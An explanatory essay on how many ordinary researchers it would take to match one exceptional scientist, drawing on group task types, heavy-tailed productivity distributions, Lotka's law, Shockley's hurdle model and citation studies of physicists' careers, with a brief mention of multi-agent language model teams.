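# Whether Many Ordinary Researchers Can Match One Exceptional Scientist

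## What would it take for many researchers to match one?

A small share of scientists produces a large share of published papers and of the most cited results. People who hire researchers or fund research may therefore want to know whether enough ordinary researchers could do what one exceptional scientist would have done, and if so, how many it would take. Here, an exceptional scientist is someone near the top of their field in ability or output, and an ordinary researcher is someone near the median.

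Suppose a foundation wants a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for fifty years. It can hire either one exceptional mathematician or a thousand ordinary ones for a year. The better choice depends on what the foundation would accept as matching the exceptional mathematician's work, and on how the work of the thousand combines.

The same choice now arises with AI systems, because anyone with a trained model can run many copies of it at once. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 copies of one language model (a program trained to produce text). They found that adding copies made at least one right answer more likely on some kinds of task, but averaging the copies' estimates on another kind helped very little.

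### Three meanings of "match"

The foundation might simply count theorems. If an ordinary mathematician proves two publishable theorems a year and the exceptional one proves twenty, ten ordinary mathematicians match the exceptional one's output, and a thousand produce a hundred times as much.

But the foundation wants one particular theorem, so only the best result counts. Suppose the exceptional mathematician has an even chance of finding the proof within the year, and each ordinary one has a chance of one in a thousand. If the ordinary mathematicians work independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of people. That chance falls to one half with 693 people, so a thousand are slightly better than the exceptional mathematician, with a 63% chance of success. If each ordinary mathematician's chance is instead one in a million, a thousand of them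 have only about a 0.1% chance, and the foundation would need about 693,000 to reach even odds. No number would be enough if the proof depends on an idea that no ordinary mathematician would reach in a year.

The answer can also depend on whether parts of the work can be done at the same time. Suppose a proof has forty steps, each of which has to wait for the one before, and an exceptional mathematician needs a week for a step where an ordinary one needs a month. The exceptional mathematician finishes in forty weeks and the ordinary one in three years and four months. Adding ordinary colleagues does little to shorten this, because nobody can start a step until the previous one is done. If a thousand of them attempt every step and the quickest shares the answer, they save only as much time as the quickest can save. But if the proof splits into a thousand separate cases and each person completes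 one a day, the thousand finish in a day, while an exceptional mathematician who works ten times as fast needs a hundred days.

The substitution ratio is the number of ordinary researchers needed to equal one exceptional researcher on a stated measure. In the foundation's case, the ratio is 10 for the number of theorems, and 693, 693,000 or infinite for the conjecture, depending on how hard the problem is for ordinary researchers. Counting attempts instead of people can give a very different ratio. When success is rare, a scientist who makes ten times as many attempts as a colleague, each five times as likely to succeed, equals about fifty such colleagues, but each of the scientist's attempts equals only five of a colleague's.

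### Sums, best attempts and weakest links

Much of the variation in the ratio comes from how individual contributions combine. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner worked this out for groups of all kinds. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers had often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they can accomplish. His formula sets actual productivity equal to potential productivity minus losses from faulty process, such as poor coordination or weak motivation. Jorgensen (1973) tested it in *Group size*, a dissertation with Steiner on the committee. Potential productivity depends on the type of task. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe the three types from Steiner's 1972 classification that psychologists have studied most.

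In an additive task, such as sorting a million photographs of galaxies by shape, the members' contributions add up. Twice as many people could potentially sort twice as many photographs, and an astronomer who sorts five times as fast as an ordinary colleague is worth five colleagues, whether the project employs ten people or ten thousand. Real groups fall somewhat short of the sum. In *The Ringelmann effect*, Ingham, Levinger, Graves and colleagues (1974) had people pull a rope in groups of one to six. The average pull per person dropped when a second and a third person joined, and hardly dropped further with the fourth, fifth and sixth. Groups also lose output when contributions overlap. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck explain that when a group collects ideas, an idea that three members have counts once. They also report that people who write down ideas in separate rooms usually produce more in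 total than the same number of people who meet, chiefly because only one person can talk at a time in a meeting.

Proving the foundation's conjecture is a disjunctive task, meaning that only the best attempt counts. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of personality and team performance, uses a research team proving a theorem as its example of such a task. Jorgensen expresses a group's potential on these tasks as the chance that at least one member can solve the problem alone. If a fraction q of people cannot, that chance is 1 − qⁿ for a group of n. When q is one half, two people have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%, while the twenty-first adds less than one chance in a million. Returns diminish much more slowly on very hard problems. If each person's chance is one in a thousand, the second person almost doubles the group's chance, and the hundredth still adds about nine tenths as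 much as the first.

The formula assumes that a group which contains the right answer will adopt it. But many tasks lack what psychologists call a eureka effect, where people recognise a correct solution as soon as they see it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which three-man US Air Force crews solved a problem first alone and then together. One crew in ten failed to choose the correct answer when the pilot, who had the highest status, had found it beforehand, compared with one in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. A proof comes fairly close to having a eureka effect because other mathematicians can check it line by line, but the right hypothesis about the cause of a disease may look much like the 999 wrong ones until somebody runs the experiment.

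A conjunctive task succeeds only if every part of it does. Suppose a space telescope has twenty components, each built by a different team, and one faulty component ruins the mission. If each team has a 99% chance of getting its part right, the telescope has an 82% chance of working. At 95% per team, that chance falls to 36%. Adding people can make failure more likely, because every further component might be faulty, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that a larger group is more likely to include a very weak member. Extra people help only if managers can use them to make individual components more reliable. If two independent 95% teams build each component, and managers test both versions and keep one that works, the telescope's chance of working rises to 95%, compared with 82% for single 99% teams. This remedy requires tests that can tell a working part from a faulty one. For tasks that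 divide into unequal parts, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck mention the less expensive remedy of giving the hard parts to the strongest members.

Few research projects belong to one type throughout. In developing a drug, screening a hundred thousand compounds is additive, working out why one of them acts on the disease is closer to disjunctive, and the clinical trial has conjunctive features, since a fault in the dosing or record-keeping can spoil it. A laboratory may have more people than it needs for the first stage and still be stuck for years at the second.

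### Why headcount misleads

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the classic account of why people of lesser ability don't add up to one of greater ability. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), he asked why top performers earn so much more than those just below them, when most of the audience can barely hear the difference. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* reduces his explanation to two elements. The first is imperfect substitution, which means that lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent. An evening of mediocre singers doesn't replace one outstanding performance, and a patient whose surgeon is slightly less likely to save her life can't make up the difference by hiring a second such surgeon. The second is joint consumption, which means that many people can share the same performance. A recording can serve a million listeners at little more than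 the cost of serving a thousand, so the best performer can supply most of the market.

Both elements apply to the foundation's conjecture. A hundred failed proofs are worth much less than one that works, and a published proof serves every mathematician who can read it. They apply poorly to the galaxy photographs, where it doesn't matter who sorted each one.

Measuring the size of a research effort by headcount, as is usual, assumes that researchers are perfect substitutes for one another. An institute of 100 ordinary researchers has the same headcount as one with 99 ordinary researchers and one exceptional scientist, but how much their results differ depends on the work. If the work is additive and the exceptional scientist does as much as ten colleagues, the second institute produces 9% more. If the work is a single problem that an ordinary researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of solving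 and the exceptional scientist has a one-in-two chance of solving, the first institute's chance of success is about one in ten thousand and the second's is about one in two. If the work is a project with 100 indispensable parts, one per person, and ordinary researchers succeed 99% of the time while the exceptional scientist always does, the project's chance of success is 36.6% at the first institute and 37.0% at the second.

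Rosen's theory also makes it hard to measure talent by success. As Adler (2005) notes in *Stardom and Talent*, Rosen believed that superstars are more talented than their rivals, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent. Adler doubts that superstars are more talented at all, and argues that large differences in success can arise among similarly talented performers. If either of them is right about science too, a researcher with fifty times the citations of a colleague need not have close to fifty times the ability.

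### Averages, spreads and tails

The number of ordinary researchers needed to match an exceptional one also depends on how much their output differs. In one hypothetical group of ten researchers, nine each produce one important result in a career and the tenth produces 91. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, is 10, although nobody produces close to 10 results. The median is 1. The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the mean, is 27. It is calculated by averaging the squared distances from the mean and taking the square root. In a second group of ten, five researchers produce 8 results each and five produce 12. Their mean is also 10, but their standard deviation is 2. If a member with the lowest output replaced one with the highest, the first group's total would fall from 100 to 10, while the second group's would fall from 100 to 96.

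Many quantities follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, in which about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean. About one case in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. Human height roughly follows this distribution. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio between the largest and smallest populations of American towns is at least 150,000.

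A distribution as lopsided as that of town sizes is called heavy-tailed. Very large values are far more common than under a normal curve, and a few cases make up much of the total. One common form is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) explains that independent influences lead to a normal distribution when they add and a log-normal one when they multiply. If a discovery requires five stages of work and one scientist is 50% better than her colleagues at each, she is 50% better overall when the stages add. When they multiply, she is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as good.

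The other form is the power law, where the share of cases above a value x falls as x to the power of −α. With α at 2, tripling x divides the share by nine, however large x is. (Newman's exponents are one higher because he defines them by the height of the curve rather than the share of cases above a point.) The figures below compare three imaginary fields. In the normal one, the standard deviation is half the median. In the log-normal one, each standard deviation on the logarithmic scale triples a researcher's output.

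| Output, as a multiple of the median | Normal | Log-normal | Power law (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 18 |
| above 9 | practically nobody | 1 in 44 | 1 in 160 |
| above 27 | practically nobody | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,500 |
| above 81 | practically nobody | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

The most productive tenth of researchers does 19% of the work in the normal field and 43% in the log-normal field. Who counts as exceptional matters much more in the log-normal field, where a one-in-44 researcher produces as much as nine median colleagues and a one-in-32,000 researcher produces as much as 81. In the normal field, researchers at those levels produce as much as two and three median colleagues, respectively.

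Heavy tails also make ordinary summary statistics unreliable. Newman shows that a power law has no meaningful standard deviation when α is 2 or less, and no meaningful mean when it is 1 or less. Any sample still has an average, but that average depends on the largest case in the sample and may be very different in the next one. American city populations, with an α of about 1.3, have a usable mean but no usable standard deviation. Newman calculates that the largest tenth of those cities holds about 60% of their combined population.

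He also warns that a power law is only one of several curves that may fit lopsided data. In the table, the log-normal field has more people than the power-law field at every level up to 27 times the median, and fewer at 81 times. A field of a few thousand researchers would probably have nobody at 81 times the median, so it could easily be impossible to tell from its records which of the two curves it follows.

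## How unequal is scientific output?

The best-known count of scientists' papers comes from *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (Lotka, 1926). Lotka used the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, which listed practically all new work in chemistry. He counted the entries for each of the 6,891 authors whose names began with A or B.

### Lotka's law

Of these chemists, 3,991 had one entry, about a quarter as many had two, and about an eighth as many had three. Lotka summed this up in a rule now called Lotka's law: the number of people with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so people with one paper should make up 1/1.64, or 61%, of all authors, compared with the 58% Lotka found.

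| Papers in ten years | Chemists expected under the law | Chemists counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,189 | 3,991 |
| 2 | 1,047 | 1,059 |
| 3 | 465 | 493 |
| 4 | 262 | 287 |
| 5 | 168 | 184 |
| 6 to 10 | 361 | 458 |
| 11 to 30 | 261 | 348 |
| 31 to 100 | 96 | 67 |
| more than 100 | 42 | 4 |

The law fits well up to five papers. Lotka noted that very productive people were somewhat more common than it implies. This is true of those with 6 to 30 papers, but only four chemists had more than 100, and the law implies 42. One of the four, Abderhalden, had 346 entries, three times as many as anyone else. Lotka suggested treating such counts separately because they weren't one person's unassisted work, as he had credited every joint paper to its senior author.

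Lotka also counted the entries for 1,325 physicists in Auerbach's historical tables of physics, which list only outstanding contributions made up to 1900. The pattern was almost the same, with 59% of the physicists appearing once. The most productive 1% had about 11% of the entries in physics and 16% in chemistry. So the inequality doesn't come only from people who publish many minor papers.

### Price's square-root law

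The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten people would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, a hundred people would. If this were right, making a field a hundred times larger would give it only ten times as many leading contributors.

Price's law, under which the square root of the number of researchers in a field produces half of its papers, fits Lotka's data badly. The square root of his 6,891 chemists is 83, but the 83 most productive had only 18% of the entries, and it took about 600 to reach half. Among the physicists, the top 36 (again the square root of the total) had 22%, and it took about 180 to reach half.

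Price's law would follow from Lotka's if Lotka's held even for the most prolific authors. Under Lotka's law, roughly 4,189/n chemists have at least n papers, so one person should have about 4,000. Then 86 people with more than 48 papers each would account for half the total, close to Price's 83. But nobody wrote 4,000 papers in ten years, and without a few authors that prolific, it takes many more people to make up half.

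### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, became curious about these differences while managing a research group at Bell Labs. He collected the publication records of staff at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider range than in running speed or rate of speech. The rates seemed to follow a log-normal distribution.

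The fiftyfold figure can't include everyone, because some researchers publish nothing and a ratio to zero is undefined. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reproduced Shockley's data for 161 men at Los Alamos, who published 258 papers in four years. More than a third of the men published nothing.

Shockley explained the log-normal shape by treating a paper as the result of clearing eight hurdles:

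1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing it adequately
6. making good use of criticism
7. being determined enough to submit it
8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

A researcher's rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each of eight hurdles. If an ordinary researcher has a 50% chance at each hurdle, about four in a thousand ideas become papers. If a colleague has a 75% chance at each, about 100 of her thousand ideas become papers. She is about 26 times (1.5⁸) as productive, although she isn't extraordinary at anything. But if she is very bad at writing and has only a 5% chance at that step, about seven of her thousand ideas become papers.

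Shockley offered another explanation, in which a scientist's rate of invention depends on how many ideas he can keep in mind at once. If an invention combines three ideas, someone who can hold four ideas has four combinations to try, while someone who can hold eight has 56.

A reader commenting on *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on an ecology blog, pointed out that under the hurdle model, collaborators can cover for each other's weaknesses. A poor writer who is good at everything else can team up with a good writer who never thinks of a good problem, and together they may do as well as someone who is good at all eight steps. Two researchers who each have a 50% chance at every step can't gain this way and can only make more attempts. Other readers thought the model might be wrong altogether, since early success attracts money and staff, which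 could produce the same lopsided distribution without large differences in skill.

Shockley also noticed that salaries vary much less than output. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of Wang and Barabási's *The Science of Science*, the best-paid employees earn at most 50% to 100% more than their peers. If an exceptional scientist writes ten times as many papers as an ordinary one for twice the salary, getting the same number of papers from ordinary researchers costs five times as much in salaries.

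### Which curve fits the top?

Lotka's power law and Shockley's log-normal curve are hard to tell apart over the range of output where most scientists fall. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal curve bends downwards, but a short piece of a gentle bend looks straight. Evidence to distinguish them therefore has to come from the most productive scientists. Only 71 of Lotka's chemists had more than 30 papers, and he left them out when fitting his line because their numbers fluctuated too much.

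The figures below are for the same imaginary log-normal and power-law fields as in the earlier table.

| | Log-normal | Power law (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from the top 1% | 11% | 10% |
| Share from the top 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Share from the top 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Number of one-in-100 researchers equal to a one-in-a-million researcher | 14 | 100 |

The top 1% as a group matter about equally in both fields. But under the power law, every further hundredfold step in rarity multiplies output by ten. Under the log-normal curve, the multiple keeps shrinking, from 4.6 between one in 100 and one in 10,000 to 3.1 between one in 10,000 and one in a million. So someone who wants to replace the best scientist in the world with several very good ones needs to know which curve is right, even if the scientists' outputs can simply be added together.

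Lotka's own law is more extreme than the power law in the table. The share of authors with more than n papers falls roughly as 1/n, which makes α about 1, too low for a meaningful average. But his data don't follow this law for the most productive authors. When Zener (1970) replotted the data in *Statistical Theories of Success*, the first six points lay almost exactly on a straight line, but the number of very productive authors fell far below it. The log-normal curve didn't fit these authors either.

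Zener preferred a third curve. Like Shockley, he multiplied independent factors, but he gave each factor a maximum and made every value from zero to that maximum equally likely. The average of such a factor is half its maximum, so with n factors nobody can produce more than 2ⁿ times the group's average. With three factors, the curve fitted the Los Alamos group and put the limit at eight times the average, or about 13 papers in four years. With eight factors, it fitted Lotka's chemists across the whole range, with a limit of about 600 papers.

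This is a good fit, but the choice of eight factors depends heavily on one man. Zener chose eight by comparing the average chemist with the most productive one, Abderhalden, whose total Lotka had warned against taking at face value. Without Abderhalden, the same method gives six factors and a limit of about 150 papers.

Larger samples are more informative. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows a log-normal curve fitted to more than three million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature, for 1969 to 2004. The distribution of papers per scientist therefore probably has a thinner tail than Lotka's. This is also what one would expect, because even a scientist with many assistants has limited time to write or supervise papers. Citations have no comparable limit, since being cited more often takes no extra work from the scientist.

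### How concentrated is output today?

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) examined 15.1 million authors in the Scopus database from 1996 to 2011. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that fewer than 1% of them published at least one paper every year. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of papers with more than 1,000 citations. A paper by at least one member of the group was therefore about nine times as likely to pass 1,000 citations as a paper by none.

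This doesn't mean that 1% of scientists did 42% of the work, because a paper counts towards the group's share if any one of its authors belongs to it. If each of those papers had one such author and four others, dividing credit equally would give the group about 8% of all papers. Large collaborations add to the problem, since a paper with thousands of authors will almost certainly include somebody who publishes every year. The 2012 paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, had 2,932 authors (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015, *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics*).

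The other 99% of authors also include students who left research after one paper and people who started or retired during the sixteen years, so they are a strange standard for an ordinary researcher whom a foundation might hire. Paul Erdős, arguably the most prolific mathematician of the twentieth century, wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers over about sixty years. In 2015 the typical scientist put their name to about 2.5 papers a year, which would come to 150 over sixty years, so about ten such scientists would match Erdős's output. But the median chemist in Lotka's index had one paper in ten years, and it would take about 250 people at that rate to match him. The comparison mixes fields and periods, but it shows how much the substitution ratio depends on who counts as ordinary.

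Scientific output is unequal in a similar way across many fields. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, analysed 7.7 million articles published between 2003 and 2011. They sorted the articles into 30 fields and counted each researcher once in every field where they had published, so 9.6 million people accounted for 17.2 million author records. Average output and citation rates differed widely between fields, but the distributions around those averages had very similar shapes. The same was true when they ranked people by average citations per article instead of number of articles.

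These two measures were uncorrelated, so the people who published the most were not generally those with the most citations per paper. A foundation that chose exceptional scientists by number of papers would pick a different group from one that chose by citations per paper. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas also looked separately at authors who were above their field's average. Citations per article were about as unequally distributed in this smaller group as in the whole. This is how a power law behaves, because its upper part has the same shape as the rest.

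### What the counts miss

Joint papers make individual output hard to measure. If ten mathematicians each write one paper a year and all sign one another's papers, each is credited with ten a year, though the group still produces only ten. In their main analysis, Ruiz-Castillo and Costas gave every author full credit for each article and counted articles separately in each field, which turned 7.7 million articles into 48.2 million. Dividing the credit among coauthors avoids this inflation, but *Breakdown of the robustness property of Lotka's Law* (1992) shows that the divided totals no longer follow Lotka's distribution. The broader finding still holds, since Ruiz-Castillo and Costas got essentially the same results when they divided the credit.

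Comparisons between fields are even less reliable. *Productivity of a Scientist* cites American data in which the average member of a history department had 1.2 publications in five years, compared with 10.5 in chemistry. But historians put much of their work into books, each of which counts as one publication. Biomedical researchers cite one another far more than mathematicians do, so ranking all scientists by citations would partly reflect which field they work in.

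A researcher's apparent rank can also depend on the database. Mingers and Leydesdorff describe a comparison of three British business schools in which the most prolific researcher had 109 publications. Google Scholar, which searches the web, found 92% of them, while Web of Science, which covers selected journals, found 40%. Databases can merge two people with the same name into one very productive scientist, or split one person into several.

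None of these corrections would show how important a piece of work is. Laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on hundreds of papers without being the source of the ideas. Some scientists split one study into as many papers as they can. Citations help separate such papers from influential ones, but physicists who use special relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1905 paper, because they now learn the theory from textbooks. Comparing citation totals also means treating influence as additive. A hundred papers with 50 citations each have the same total as one paper with 5,000, even if the one paper solved a problem that the researchers who wrote the other hundred could never have solved.

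## Do top scientists differ in ability, luck or support?

Suppose one of the foundation's thousand mathematicians proves a famous conjecture and the other 999 prove nothing important. If they all had the same chance, she was lucky, and another thousand ordinary mathematicians would be just as likely to produce the next such proof. If she is much more able than the rest, another thousand without anyone like her may prove nothing important. If she succeeded because she had four assistants and no teaching duties, the foundation could give someone else the same help. The output records would look alike in all three cases, so nobody can tell from a heavy-tailed distribution alone how many ordinary researchers it would take to replace the people at the top.

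### Impact as ability times luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They picked 2,887 physicists from the *Physical Review* journals of 1893 to 2010. Each had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in all and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years. Only 5% of these physicists ever wrote a paper that received 200 or more citations in that time.

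Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. When they shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the most cited paper's timing looked the same as in the real careers. Most physicists publish their most cited paper within 20 years of their first, but only because they publish most of their papers in that period.

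The rule has exceptions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms it for scientists in general, but not for a sample of university faculty followed through the years around tenure. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) finds that a scientist's most innovative work, as opposed to the most cited, tends to come earlier than expected by chance. Daniel and Todd's literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, cites evidence of hot streaks, in which a scientist's best papers fall close together.

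Still, the rule suggests treating a career as a series of draws. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all scientists draw from the same distribution, so that physicists differ only in how many papers they write. It fitted badly, because physicists whose other papers were well cited had more citations for their best paper than the model predicted. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that a miscalculation by Sinatra and colleagues exaggerated this failure, but he agrees that a model with lasting differences between scientists fits better.

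In that second model, a paper's impact is Q × p. The factor p represents luck and is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. Q, called the Q parameter, is fixed for each scientist. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5, so the first would get almost seven times as many citations as the third from a project of the same potential.

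Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Q + log p, so the variances of the two parts (their squared standard deviations) can be added. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q. Luck therefore accounts for 82% of the variance in the log citations of single papers. Raising log p by one standard deviation multiplies a paper's citations by 2.6, and raising log Q by one standard deviation multiplies them by 1.6.

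Over a whole career, luck matters much less because it averages out. A typical career in the fitted model has 28 papers, so the variance of the average luck is 0.93/28, or about 0.03, less than a sixth of the variance of log Q. One highly cited paper is therefore weak evidence that its author has a high Q, but a long record of well-cited papers is strong evidence.

The balance between luck and Q differs in other data. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the same model to 28 fields of science, film, music and literature. Luck varied only slightly more than Q in every field. Its share of the variance was 52% in theoretical computer science and 56% in space science and astronomy. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2,887 physicists had all lasted 20 years in research, which would remove many people with a low Q, whereas Janosov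 and colleagues required only ten papers. Another is that a field as broad as engineering contains specialities with different citation habits, which would show up as differences in Q.

The substitution ratio depends on which of these estimates is used. The variances for physics imply that someone in the top 1% has a Q 2.9 times the median. If luck's share were 55% and the total variation stayed the same, their Q would be 5.3 times the median.

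### How many ordinary papers equal one by a top physicist?

Three papers by a median physicist together get about as many citations as one by a physicist whose Q is in the top 1%. It takes many more to match that one paper's chance of being very highly cited. The figures below follow from the fitted model for physics.

| Citations in ten years | Chance for a paper by a median physicist | Chance for a paper by a top-1% physicist | Median physicists' papers needed to equal one |
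|---|---|---|---|
| more than 20 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| more than 200 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 150 | 39 |
| more than 1,000 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 57,000 | 220 |

To reach any given number of citations, the median physicist needs 2.9 times as much luck as the top physicist. The ratio of their chances grows from row to row because luck in the model is log-normal. Under a power law with α = 2, it would be about 8 in every row. Daniel and Todd note that Sinatra and colleagues didn't compare the log-normal curve with other heavy-tailed ones. This makes the bottom row especially uncertain, because it concerns papers far more successful than nearly all those in the data.

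The ratio is finite with either curve. In the model, a physicist with a low Q could write any paper, so enough attempts always make up for a lower Q. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding by Sinatra and colleagues.

They conclude that writing more papers does little for scientists with a low Q. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for the best one to get about 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 and the same number of papers can expect about 250 for the best one. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. But both gains are a little over 20%, as expected when Q multiplies luck. A Q of 1.2 is also in about the bottom 5% of the fitted distribution, so ordinary physicists would do better than the first physicist.

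### Do more attempts bring proportionally more hits?

In the 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that each work a person produces has the same probability of success. *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) traces the random-impact rule back to this idea. The equal-odds claim extends it by assuming that the probability is also the same for every scientist, so that hits rise in proportion to attempts. A scientist with 100 papers would then have, on average, twice as many hits as one with 50. Exceptional scientists would mainly be people who make many attempts, and a group of ordinary researchers could match one by making as many attempts between them.

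Janosov and colleagues use the name "equal-odds-rule" for the weaker claim that a person's best work comes at a random point in their career. A physicist's best paper could fall anywhere in her career even if all her papers were better than any of her colleague's.

The data on physicists count against the stronger claim. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q rises with the number of papers, whereas under equal odds the two should be unrelated. Their estimates imply a correlation of about 0.34. In their model, a physicist with 56 papers typically has a Q about 20% higher than one with 28. On average, the more prolific physicist has 2.6 times as many papers with over 20 citations and 3.7 times as many with over 200. Equal odds would give twice as many of each. Of five ways to pick out Nobel laureates, ranking physicists by Q was the best and ranking them by number of papers was the worst.

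The equal-odds claim fits better with Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's much larger sample, in which the number of articles a scientist wrote was uncorrelated with citations per article. But two groups of scientists may average the same number of citations per article even if one group writes nearly all the articles cited more than 1,000 times.

### Is Q really ability?

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but they write that its origin is unknown. The mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a good education, a rich university or a popular speciality. In *New study*, a Northeastern University news article about the research, Sinatra says Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may partly reflect where a scientist works, or even gender.

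Q seems to stay stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers, and in 95% of them the difference between the two estimates was no larger than chance would produce. Talent would explain this stability, but so would steady support, such as that of a physicist who spends forty years at a laboratory with excellent equipment.

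Simkin shows that similar patterns can arise without any differences in talent. He draws on evidence that scientists copy most of their citations from other papers' reference lists. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists who each published 25 papers. The first citations were random. In each later round, 90% of new citations were copied from earlier ones and 10% were self-citations. The chance of copying a citation rose with the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. In more than half of his simulations, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most cited papers after 20 rounds, which represent ten years. If citations were pure luck, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

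So a persistently high citation rate doesn't prove that a scientist is more able. But all the papers in the simulation appear at once, so it can't test Sinatra and colleagues' finding that most physicists' later papers didn't do markedly better than their early ones. If fame built up over decades were the main cause of a high Q, one might expect a famous scientist's later papers to do markedly better.

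Simkin also found that only 22 of 60 Fields medallists and 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners were on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. However, fewer than 1% of all mathematicians make the list, so the rate among Abel Prize winners is still about 29 times the usual rate. Citations therefore seem to reflect some of what prize committees value in mathematics. But if they are as poor a guide to important proofs as the missing winners suggest, the ratios in the table above may be very different from the number of mathematicians the foundation would need.

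### Success that leads to more success

Simkin's model is a case of cumulative advantage, in which an early success makes later ones more likely. Famous scientists tend to receive more credit, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. Early success can also bring money, good collaborators and a secure job. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, scientists whose first ten papers were well cited were slightly more likely to stay in research.

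Cumulative advantage is hard to tell apart from talent, because in either case people who have succeeded before tend to succeed again. Wang and Barabási describe a study that separated reputation from the quality of the work. It compared biomedical researchers selected by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives each about $1 million a year, with close contenders who missed out. The study counted only citations to papers published before the award, which the money couldn't have improved. The selected researchers' papers still gained a modest, short-lived citation advantage after the appointment, so reputation of this kind probably explains a small part of the differences in Q.

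Recognition can also change how much people do. In an experiment on Wikipedia, also described by Wang and Barabási, researchers sampled the site's most productive editors and gave a randomly chosen half of them an unearned "barnstar", an award that editors use to thank one another. The median productivity of this group was 60% higher than the control group's. Twelve of its members later received awards from other editors, compared with two in the control group. Talent can't explain the difference, because the first awards were given at random.

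If something similar happens in science, some of the extra work that exceptional scientists do is real, but others would have done it with the same encouragement. A foundation could then give a few ordinary researchers the money, staff and recognition that exceptional scientists already have, which would be cheaper than hiring a thousand ordinary researchers. The foundation would be worse off doing this if the exceptional scientists' advantage came mostly from ability.

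### How much could anyone have predicted?

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of Daniel and Todd's review, points out that a lottery produces very unequal winnings even though every ticket has the same chance. Funders care about differences they can see beforehand, which are usually smaller than the differences in the final results. Daniel and Todd used Sinatra and colleagues' estimates to work out how unequal each part of a physicist's record is.

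| | Top 1 in 100, as a multiple of the median | Top 1 in 10,000, as a multiple of the median | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck of a single paper (p) | 9.4 | 36 | 8.7% |
| Career citations | 7.5 | 25 | 7.2% |
| Papers in a career | 3.8 | 8.5 | 4.0% |
| Q | 2.9 | 5.5 | 3.1% |

Q is not very unequal across scientists. The 1% with the highest Q have slightly less than 3.7% of the total, which is the share of output that Daniel and Todd calculate for the top 1% of workers in jobs such as cooking. Career citations are much more unequal, mainly because they depend on both Q and the number of papers. In the fitted model, multiplying these two without any luck puts the top 1% at 7.2 times the median, close to the 7.5 for career citations. So most of the inequality in these careers doesn't come from luck in how well individual papers do.

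Even so, Q is hard to estimate early in a career. A scientist needs about 20 papers before the error in the estimate drops below 10%, and each paper needs ten years to collect its citations. As Daniel and Todd point out, an estimate based on someone's first six years of publishing is available only sixteen years after the first paper. Knowing Q also doesn't help if the scientist then leaves research, and all these figures come from people who stayed for at least 20 years.

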